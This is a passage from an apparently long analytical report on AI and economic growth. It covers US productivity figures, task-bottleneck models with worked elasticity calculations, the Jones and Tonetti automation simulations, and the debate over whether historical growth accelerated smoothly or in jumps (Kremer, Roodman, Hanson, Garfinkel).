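| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of the whole supply chain, for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry |

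The researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the twelve indicators fall in the top two groups, more than chance would suggest, since only a fifth of the simulations fall that high. But the method compares today's values with 2010 levels, so a series that has kept rising at its old pace can score as strong evidence. Both strong indicators are of this kind and were rising long before generative AI.

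One of the neutral results bears directly on the explosive-growth view. ParrotRobot wanted to know how much human labour remains in AI's supply chain. The Stanford measure for electronics comes close to showing this, because it tracks the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital once all the suppliers have been paid. That share would be rising if machines were beginning to build machines without people, but it is flat or falling slightly.

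### What American productivity figures show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% between July and September 2026, according to the latest official figures, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates vary a lot, and growth over the full year was 2.1%. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

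Some economists attribute part of the improvement to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, Fortune reported in February 2026. He thought American companies were moving from an investment phase, in which they spend on AI and reorganise, to a "harvest phase", in which the results show up in output. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

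The timing so far does not fit well with AI raising productivity growth. US productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish newspaper report on the same release. Most surveys found that more people were using AI at work over that period.

The size of the speedup is also hard to explain with AI alone. Productivity has grown seven-tenths of a point a year faster since late 2019, leaving it nearly 5% above its old trend. Even the top of Narayanan's range, 0.875%, is less than a fifth of that. His figures on hours are out of date, but use would have to be several times greater to account for most of the difference.

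High output with little hiring has other explanations. Economists quoted in *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times in January 2026, said that trade and immigration policy had reduced both the demand for workers and the supply. Spending on AI was probably also raising output, which it can do without any gain in technology.

Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall is in the direction Nordhaus's test requires, but it can also reflect higher profits or weaker bargaining power.

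### Results that would count against this view

Acemoglu's estimate would be easy to refute, because if AI added just 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, the total gain would pass his ten-year figure in under four years. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be consistent with that gain, and even with a repeat of the computer boom, when American productivity grew about 3% a year.

People who expect AI to affect growth as earlier technologies did would find it hard to explain American labour productivity growth above 4% a year for five years, starting this decade. Total factor productivity would have to rise too, to rule out a boom that consisted mostly of building data centres. Total hours worked would have to stay level or rise, because productivity can rise in a recession when the least productive firms close.

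Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing release should change anyone's mind about their thesis, so better models alone would not settle the matter. The share of working hours in which people use AI would give an earlier indication. If it rose from a few per cent to a quarter within five years, and each of those hours still yielded a quarter more work, productivity would rise by about a percentage point a year, and adoption would be far faster than for the electric motor.

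## The case that scarce tasks will slow the gains

Under Hulten's theorem, the gain from making a task cheaper depends on that task's share of the economy, but the share rarely stays the same. Farms now produce far more food with far fewer people, and farming's share of GDP has been falling towards zero because people don't eat ten times as much when food gets cheap. Each further improvement in farming therefore adds less to growth. In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why spending shifts towards services that are slow to improve, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Teachers and barbers serve about as many people an hour as they used to, but their employers must pay them enough to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen.

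In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI, which they treat as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

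### Output when some tasks become free

Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Machines produce an amount X₁ of each task in the first group, and people produce an amount X₂ of each task in the second. Output is

Y = [a X₁^ρ + (1−a) X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the share of tasks in the first group. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 1/(1−ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches one and the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below one and neither group can make up for a shortage of the other.

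If ρ = −1, the elasticity is one half. Suppose machines do half the tasks, and X₁ and X₂ both equal 1, so output is 1. If X₁ doubles, output rises by a third. If X₁ instead rises to 10, output reaches 1.82, and the automated tasks' share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, as Baumol would have expected. Doubling X₁ again, from 10 to 20, adds only 5% to output.

As X₁ grows without limit, the term X₁^ρ shrinks to nothing, which leaves

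Y = (1−a)^(1/ρ) X₂

With ρ = −1 this is X₂/(1−a), so unlimited output of half the tasks doubles total output, unlimited output of 90% multiplies it by 10, and unlimited output of 99% multiplies it by 100. Moving from 98% to 99% doubles output, just as automating the first half did. Once machines do every task, the formula sets no ceiling, so the bottleneck view allows for enormous growth eventually.

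These results keep X₂ fixed, which assumes that people stop working once machines take over their tasks. Aghion and his co-authors instead assume that these people move to the remaining tasks. If machines do half the tasks, twice as many people can then work on each of the others, and the multiples become 4 and 100. The second is the figure in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. The table gives the multiples for other elasticities.

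| Elasticity between tasks | Half automated, workers stay | Nine tenths automated, workers stay | Half automated, workers move | Nine tenths automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 32 | 5.7 | 316 |

Whether people can change jobs matters about as much as the elasticity does. A translator can't become an electrician in a month, so the columns where workers stay in their jobs are better guides to the first few years, and the other columns are better for later decades.

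### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use this kind of model to ask what automation has done for American growth and what AI might add. Their preferred elasticity is 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, and they find that unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. They assume cognitive work is a third of the economy, and find that if machines did all of it at no cost, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. That calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers took up the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already in those jobs, the same formula would give a gain of nearly half.

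In their historical analysis, Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper than a person, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes over the following years, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American business as a whole. They calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, US TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

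The model also shows how growth could stay steady through a century of automation. Aghion and his co-authors showed that growth is constant if machines take over a constant fraction, x, of the remaining human tasks each year. When x is small and machines are plentiful, output per person grows at about x/(1−σ). Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7% a year, which with an elasticity σ of 0.3 gives growth of about 2.4%, a little above the American average since 1880. Growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical pace.

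To look ahead, they let automation speed up research as well as production, so that new ideas lead to more automation. They run the model once with machines improving at the past rate for business generally, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry. The figures are from their March 2026 draft.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
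|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | About 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above its old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. But in the slower simulation, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from decades of GDP figures which path the economy was on.

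Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of them. The faster one already has the timing wrong, since American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since late 2019 rather than the simulated 4%. It may still describe what happens after AI becomes widespread, with a later start.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers have also changed a good deal. In January they wrote that machines' lead over people was at least 5 points a year across industries, and in March they reduced this to 3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes about half of past growth to automation, not 87%. Jones's slides from May show growth reaching 13% in the faster simulation, compared with just under 10% in the March draft.

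The historical results depend heavily on one measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Changing the elasticity has a much smaller effect, since the minimum lead is still 2.2 points a year with an elasticity of 0.1.

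### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists usually estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour by observing how many machines firms use per worker when wages are higher or lower. An elasticity of 0.3 means that if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 3% more machines per worker. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of many such studies, whose preferred estimate is 0.3, and two other papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

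Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response by an investor who heard Jones speak, reports that a later draft uses an elasticity of 0.2. Epoch AI's GATE model uses about 0.6, though Potlogea and Ho report that even much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a surge in growth.

Probably none of these numbers applies to a task that becomes thousands of times cheaper, because the studies compare wages that differ only modestly. The long-run elasticity is probably higher, because over decades people can redesign products and buildings to need less of whatever is scarce. Builders did this when they replaced plastered walls with factory-made panels.

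Computers are the best example of a very large fall in price. Jones and Tonetti point out that a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. As they argue, this is exactly what an elasticity below one would produce, but it doesn't by itself support a figure as low as 0.3. If computers were still used only for the jobs they did in 2000, an elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced their share to almost nothing. The share fell by less than a third, so either people kept finding new work for computers or the elasticity is much closer to one.

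The formula for steady growth suggests that Jones's slow-growth result also depends heavily on the pace of automation, though Bayesian Investor attributes it almost entirely to the low elasticity. If machines take over 2% of human tasks a year, raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts growth from 2.5% to about 4%. Keeping the elasticity at 0.2 but raising the pace of automation to 20% a year lifts growth to more than 30%. The critic's main point still holds because it concerns the pace of automation. If general-purpose robots can do the remaining human tasks, the elasticity between those tasks and the rest no longer keeps growth down, and shortages of energy or land limit it instead.

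### Physical work, human company and the law

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and estimates that this happens in the 2040s or later in Jones's slower simulation. This difference in timing explains most of their disagreement.

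AI now controls some robots, so we can't assume that physical work will stay out of its reach. How fast robots will spread is much less certain. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop, counting from a 2005 robot-car race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and driving is only one task. Bayesian Investor replies that modern systems apply what they learn on one task to others, so progress should come on many physical tasks at once. This is a good reason to expect robots to improve faster than self-driving cars did. Bayesian Investor's essay also relies on the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, but those are largely software tasks, so they provide little evidence about physical work such as wiring a house.

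Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, describe the limiting case, in which physical and cognitive work are such poor substitutes that growth from AI eventually stops. They consider it highly uncertain how close the economy is to that case.

Some limits on growth would remain even with excellent robots. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas point to scarce physical inputs and to "relational" goods, which people value because another person provides them. They think annual growth of 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline for rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%. They have also bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Winning the bet would count against the most aggressive forecasts but would not confirm their baseline,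 because even Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation stays below 15% until after 2040.

Tasks that stay human forever would end a period of explosive growth, but they would not necessarily prevent one. Suppose people always do 5% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.3. If everyone moved into those tasks while machines did the rest without limit, output could rise about 72-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30% a year. If nobody moved, output could rise only 3.6-fold, enough for less than five years at that rate.

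Regulation can reserve a task for humans even after machines have learned to do it. How much that limits output depends on what the law requires. A doctor who only has to sign an AI system's diagnoses can handle far more patients than one who must examine every patient. Legislatures can change such rules, and the rising price of the protected work would give them a reason to. Regulation is therefore more likely to delay growth than to cap it, though the delay could last decades if the protected professions defend the rules well.

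Radiology shows that a profession can grow while machines get better at its best-known task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. America now has more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans. He argues that automating three quarters of a job can raise wages, because the remaining quarter becomes more valuable, while automating all of it lowers them.

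Jones warns that weak links may hasten AI's dangers even as they delay its benefits, because damaging a single link can do great harm. Someone could use a system with superhuman software skills to attack the financial system long before robots can rewire a house. Governments that wait for AI to show up in growth figures could be too late to prevent the worst misuse.

### Measuring how fast human tasks disappear

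Data on prices and spending could narrow the range of elasticities. When a task's price changes relative to other prices, relative spending on it is multiplied by the ratio of its new relative price to its old one, raised to the power 1−σ, where σ is the elasticity. If AI made software 90% cheaper, relative spending on software would fall to about a fifth of its old level with an elasticity of 0.3, fall to about two fifths with 0.6, and stay the same with an elasticity of one. Researchers would have to follow a fixed set of uses, because new uses also raise spending and would make the elasticity look too high.

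The pace of automation matters more and is probably easier to measure. A statistical agency could visit the same firms every year with a fixed list of tasks, including physical ones, and record how many hours people spend on each for a given amount of output. That would replace ChatGPT's estimates with observations. If machines took over 10% of the remaining human work each year instead of about 2%, the formula would give growth of around 16% once investment had caught up. The survey would show the change years before GDP did. If hours fell quickly in offices but hardly at all on building sites and in hospitals, and pay rose sharply in those two workplaces, the evidence would favor the bottleneck view.

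## Did growth speed up smoothly or in a few jumps?

Davidson argues, as do Erdil and Besiroglu, that a feedback loop between output and ideas sped up growth for thousands of years, and that AI could restart it. If the growth rate rose steadily as the world economy got bigger, growth of 30% a year would be a return to an old pattern. If it rose in one or two jumps and stayed roughly flat for long periods between them, history gives much less reason to expect another rise at any particular time. Economists have fitted both patterns to nearly the same data, but the data are mostly guesses for the centuries that would best distinguish the two.

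### Where the early figures come from

There are no records of world output in 10,000 BCE, so economists multiply estimates of population and income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) starts with 4 million people and $400 a year each, for a total world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices.

Most of the population figures before 1500 come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They relied on archaeology and anthropology for dates before about 200 BCE, but could use Roman and Chinese censuses for some later dates. Other published series look much the same, partly because their authors copied or adjusted earlier ones. De Long warns in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) that this agreement does not make the estimates correct.

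The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. It rests on the Malthusian theory that better technology in early societies led to more people rather than richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011) examine that theory in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries with different land. Maddison also estimated income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This implies that income fell during the Black Death, but in Europe it probably rose because so many people had died.

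| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | World output (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

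Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in this series rises about 110-fold, while income per person rises by a little over half. Claims about economic growth in that period are therefore mostly about population growth.

De Long estimated early incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he projected that relationship backwards. His early income estimates are therefore calculated from the population guesses and add no separate evidence. He also multiplied the increase in output since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods, because most of what people buy today did not exist then. This adjustment raises his estimate of the increase in world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold.

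### Why the fitted curve reaches infinity

The simplest equation for growth that speeds up with size is

growth rate = s·y^B

where y is the size of the economy or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is one, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate.

Suppose B is one and the economy is growing at 1% a year. It doubles in 50 years, and by then it is growing at 2%. The next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5. However many doublings follow, they all fit into 100 years. A smaller B gives the same result more slowly. At 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, and the total is still finite. In general, the time left before the curve reaches infinity is

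1 / (B × current growth rate)

This is called hyperbolic growth, and B only has to be above zero to produce it.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they presumably chose as a joke. The curve started to fail within a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's less technical account of his work.

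No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the curve must stop describing actual growth before the date when it reaches infinity. New ideas take time to spread, for example, and energy is limited. The important question for AI strategy is how fast growth could get before then. With B at 0.55, growth passes Davidson's threshold of 30% about six years before the curve reaches infinity.

### Kremer's test of more people, more ideas

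Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory behind their curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one by combining Malthus with the idea that inventions are non-rival. Suppose every person has the same chance of inventing something. Technology then improves at a rate h·p, where p is population and h is a constant. Suppose also that people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, until it falls back. With a fixed amount of land and output equal to A·p^α, population settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports 1/(1−α)% more people, and

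population growth = h·p / (1−α)

Population growth is proportional to population, so B is one.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the theory requires. When he estimated B from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4. Three other sets of population estimates showed a similar pattern.

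Recent centuries contribute most of the variation in growth, which weakens the test. In its simplest version, the relationship disappears in some samples that end during the decline of Rome or soon after the Black Death. Kremer reasonably attributes this to a few large disasters, and the relationship returns when he gives less weight to short periods. His theory doesn't imply that population growth will keep accelerating, because he allows families to have fewer children once they are rich enough.

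His second test relies less on the early population series. Rising seas after the last ice age cut several regions off from one another around 10,000 BCE. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology and the densest populations when Europeans restored contact around 1500.

| Region | Land area (millions of square km) | People per square km around 1500 |
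|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the probability of the five regions falling in this order by chance is 1 in 120.

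This is good evidence that large, connected populations develop technology faster, but there are only five cases, and the regions differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size. The evidence also cannot show whether growth within each region sped up smoothly, because a large region could have pulled ahead through a few breakthroughs that small ones never made.

### Roodman's model of world output

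Roodman fitted the equation to output instead of population, since families in rich countries no longer have more children when their incomes rise. He also added random shocks that affect later growth. A plague, for instance, leaves fewer people to have ideas in the following century. He could then simulate thousands of alternative histories and check how unusual the real one looks.

His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, based on 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019. When the simulations start from the level of output in 2019, half of them reach infinite output by 2047, and the probability that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Those odds assume the equation is right and don't measure how likely that is. Other choices of data from the same series move the median date to between 2041 and 2073.

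Errors in the early data change the result less than one might expect. When Roodman raised or lowered all the early figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest ones, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But this check moves all the figures in the same direction, so it doesn't test for errors that could create or hide a jump, such as an estimate that is too low for one date followed by one that is too high for the next.

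The model also misses some large changes. To test it, Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and simulated what came next. Output was higher than in about 95% of the simulations in 1820, and higher than in over 90% in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, output has been lower than in most simulations. If the misses were random shocks, high and low results should be mixed together rather than grouped by period.

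The pattern is visible without simulations. The table below compares growth in Roodman's series with the growth that his estimated equation gives without random shocks, over the same range of output.

| Period | Growth in the data, per year | Growth from the equation, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
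| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 1973 to 2019 | 3.4% | 4.7% |

The equation overestimates growth for 1,700 years, underestimates it from 1820 to 1973, and overestimates it again after that. A smooth curve fitted to a single large jump in growth would produce errors of this kind.

The last row also matters for Roodman's 2047 date, which depends on the starting growth rate as well as on B. At the level of output in 2019, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual 3%. If growth starts from 3% and B is still 0.55, the curve reaches infinity around 2080 instead.

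The estimated date depends on which centuries go into the fit, and some other fits have given dates that have already passed. Roodman's method gives a median of 2022 with De Long's figures up to 2000. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth between 500 and 1000 CE points to about 2100, while growth between 1300 and 1950 points to the later part of the 20th century.

### Hanson's growth modes

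The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the growth rate had been roughly constant for long periods, then jumped when a new way of life took over. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted this pattern to De Long's output series, using different population estimates for the oldest dates. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
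|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new mode of growth starts as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Total growth hardly changes until that part is large. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and mostly replaced it, so the change was sharp. The later change to industry was more gradual because industry and farming helped each other.

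Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve he tried, but the comparison favors his model because it has more numbers to adjust. In a fairer test, a related model with four modes, using only data up to 1900, predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000. It rose 37-fold. That figure includes part of De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods. Without the adjustment, output rose 19-fold, though Hanson's prediction would have been different too.

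Hanson's preferred model has done worse since he published it. In the model, industry accounts for half of growth's driving force by 2020, which implies that world output would be growing at about 5.7% a year by then. It was actually growing at about 3%. Jumps explain the 19th century better than Roodman's curve does, but Hanson's version of them also fails to explain why growth has not sped up recently.

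Hanson calculates that if the next jump resembled the last few, output would double every one to three weeks. Most of his estimates for when this could start fall between 2067 and 2120, though one method gives 1976 and 1996. He bases the growth rate on only three earlier jumps, including the one from growth in animal brain size to growth in the number of human hunters. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he acknowledges that data on the eras before industry are poor.

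### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy before the 20th century. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000–400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He considers it at least as plausible that the growth rate rose only once in the recorded past, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

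An error in the population estimate for the year 1 could account for much of the apparent speedup before 1500. In Roodman's series, output grows by 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.083% a year from then to 1500, about twice as fast. Roodman puts the uncertainty in that population estimate at 75% in either direction. If population and output in the year 1 were both 75% higher than he assumes, growth would be about 0.045% a year in both periods, so there would be no speedup.

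Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700 and found a plausible range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Since the range includes zero, these data don't show that growth was speeding up. They count against Kremer's value of one, but Roodman's 0.55 is just outside the range, and the data are too poor for such a small gap to matter.

Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, and that Garfinkel's definition of the hypothesis sets it equal to one. He is right that any positive B gives a curve that reaches infinity, and a value below Kremer's would only slow the approach. But Garfinkel's range shows that the data before 1700 don't settle Roodman's question either. Roodman's small standard error comes from including the Industrial Revolution, and a single jump can make B look positive even if the growth rate was constant before and after it.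 His statistical test decisively rejects constant growth over 12,000 years, which Garfinkel doesn't believe in either, but it doesn't compare Roodman's curve with a single jump.

Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, defended the smooth pattern as the simpler one. A model with several jumps has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks the data after 1500, which are the most reliable, show growth speeding up continuously. He accepts that the population estimates for the year 1 may be too uncertain to show a speedup before then.

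Garfinkel answers that a jump lasting a few centuries would also look continuous from close up. Potatoes and maize from the Americas raised population in Europe and Asia after 1500, and this may have been a lucky event rather than part of a trend. He also points out that farming societies, unlike industrial ones, got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, had few people who could read, and did hardly any organised research. The shift away from these conditions could explain a jump, though it is not clear why so many changes came together. Christiano argues that if the changes came at different times, their combined effect would look smooth.

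### When English productivity began to grow

Evidence from a single well-documented country can avoid some of these problems. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used English wages and population to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor measure of productivity, because they also rose when plague made workers scarce and fell when the population recovered. After adjusting for this, they found no productivity growth before about 1600, slow growth from then until about 1810, and faster growth afterwards.

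England's three and a half centuries without growth fit a jump better than a steady speedup. But the change was gradual and started well before steam power mattered, so it doesn't look like a sudden switch from farming to industry. England alone is also a weak test of a theory about the whole world, because it could have stagnated while ideas accumulated elsewhere, then benefited from them after 1600. French income per person, which Roodman uses to represent the most advanced economies, shows a similar pattern. It was about the same in 1820 as in 1400, then tripled by 1913.

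### Two centuries of steady growth

American income per person grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1820 to 2016, rising about 27-fold. If B were anywhere near 0.55, growth should have become several times faster in an economy that expanded this much. Instead, growth in total output has slowed, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

Growth in world income per person rose from about 0.8% a year between 1820 and 1913 to 2.2% between 1950 and 2019. Much of this increase came from countries such as Japan and China adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which they can do only until they catch up. Growth in the most advanced economies is a better measure of how fast new ideas arrive, and the American figures show no lasting speedup. This may be because rising research effort has been just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

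Roodman thinks the steady period may be a pause of a century or two in a much longer acceleration. He notes that economists have a simple theory of why growth should speed up, but none as simple for why it has been so steady. That is a fair point about theory, but the last two centuries are also the only period with good data. World output has doubled more than six times since 1820, compared with about nine times in the previous 12,000 years. If size drives growth, as Roodman believes, much of the relevant history has happened since 1820.

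### What a forecaster can use

The record is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously. World output grew by a few hundredths of a per cent a year in ancient times and grows by about 3% a year now. No plausible error in the population figures would remove that difference. Someone in 1700 who expected growth to continue at its past rate would have been badly wrong. A forecaster should therefore give some weight to another large rise in the growth rate, even without a specific theory of AI.

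How much weight to give the possibility of another jump depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. If farming and industry were the only jumps since 10,000 BCE, there have been two in 12,000 years, which suggests about a 1% chance of another by 2100. But output has doubled only about 15 times in that period and, at 3% growth a year, would double three more times by 2100, so counting in doublings suggests a chance of about one in three. Two events are far too few for either figure to be reliable, but the gap between them explains a good deal of the disagreement.

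Counting doublings makes sense if a larger economy has more chances to discover a new way of growing, as Hanson suggests. Christiano similarly expects the wait for the next speedup to depend on how quickly the economy is doubling. Counting years makes more sense if the jumps came from rare events that had little to do with the size of the economy. Kremer's evidence from isolated regions supports counting doublings, since regions with larger populations developed faster. The steady American growth record is a reason to put the chance below one in three.

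History cannot show that AI would cause the next rise in the growth rate. AI workers would have to speed up growth as growing populations once did, so evidence on what AI can do and on the returns to research should count for more than any curve fitted to ancient population figures.

A smooth speed-up would also give much more warning than a jump. With B at 0.55 and growth now at 3%, the smooth curve takes about 30 years to reach 6% and another 24 to reach 30%. In Hanson's example of a jump, growth in the first noticeable year is only 6% above its previous rate, which would mean a rise from 3% to about 3.2%. Within six years, the economy then grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Governments that waited for growth to pick up before responding would have decades to act on the smooth curve, but only a few years in a jump.

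Better data on the period before 1700 could help show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps. Archaeologists can estimate changes in population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from different times, and Garfinkel describes several such series that economists had not analysed. They tend to show bursts of growth when intensive farming began in a region. Christiano doubts that the method can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Researchers could check this by comparing the radiocarbon series with censuses in places that have both.

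Long wage and price records from outside Europe would be even more useful. China would be the best place to start because it had a large share of the world's population and has long population records. Economists could estimate productivity there from about 1000 to 1800, allowing for population as Bouscasse and his colleagues did for England. A slow but persistent rise over that period would support a positive B before the Industrial Revolution. If productivity was flat in China as well as in England until about 1600, the case for a jump would be much stronger.

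## Do returns to research allow growth to keep accelerating?

A richer economy can pay for more research, but growth keeps speeding up only if the extra research finds enough new ideas. Charles Jones published the standard model of this in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes its central equation as

yearly improvement in A = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

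Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. With a fixed research staff, growth slows as A rises. For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

If λ/β is one half, the number of researchers must grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing at 2%. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because technology comes from research inside the model, but its long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers, which the model takes as given. The ratio λ/β is the r in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth.

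### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

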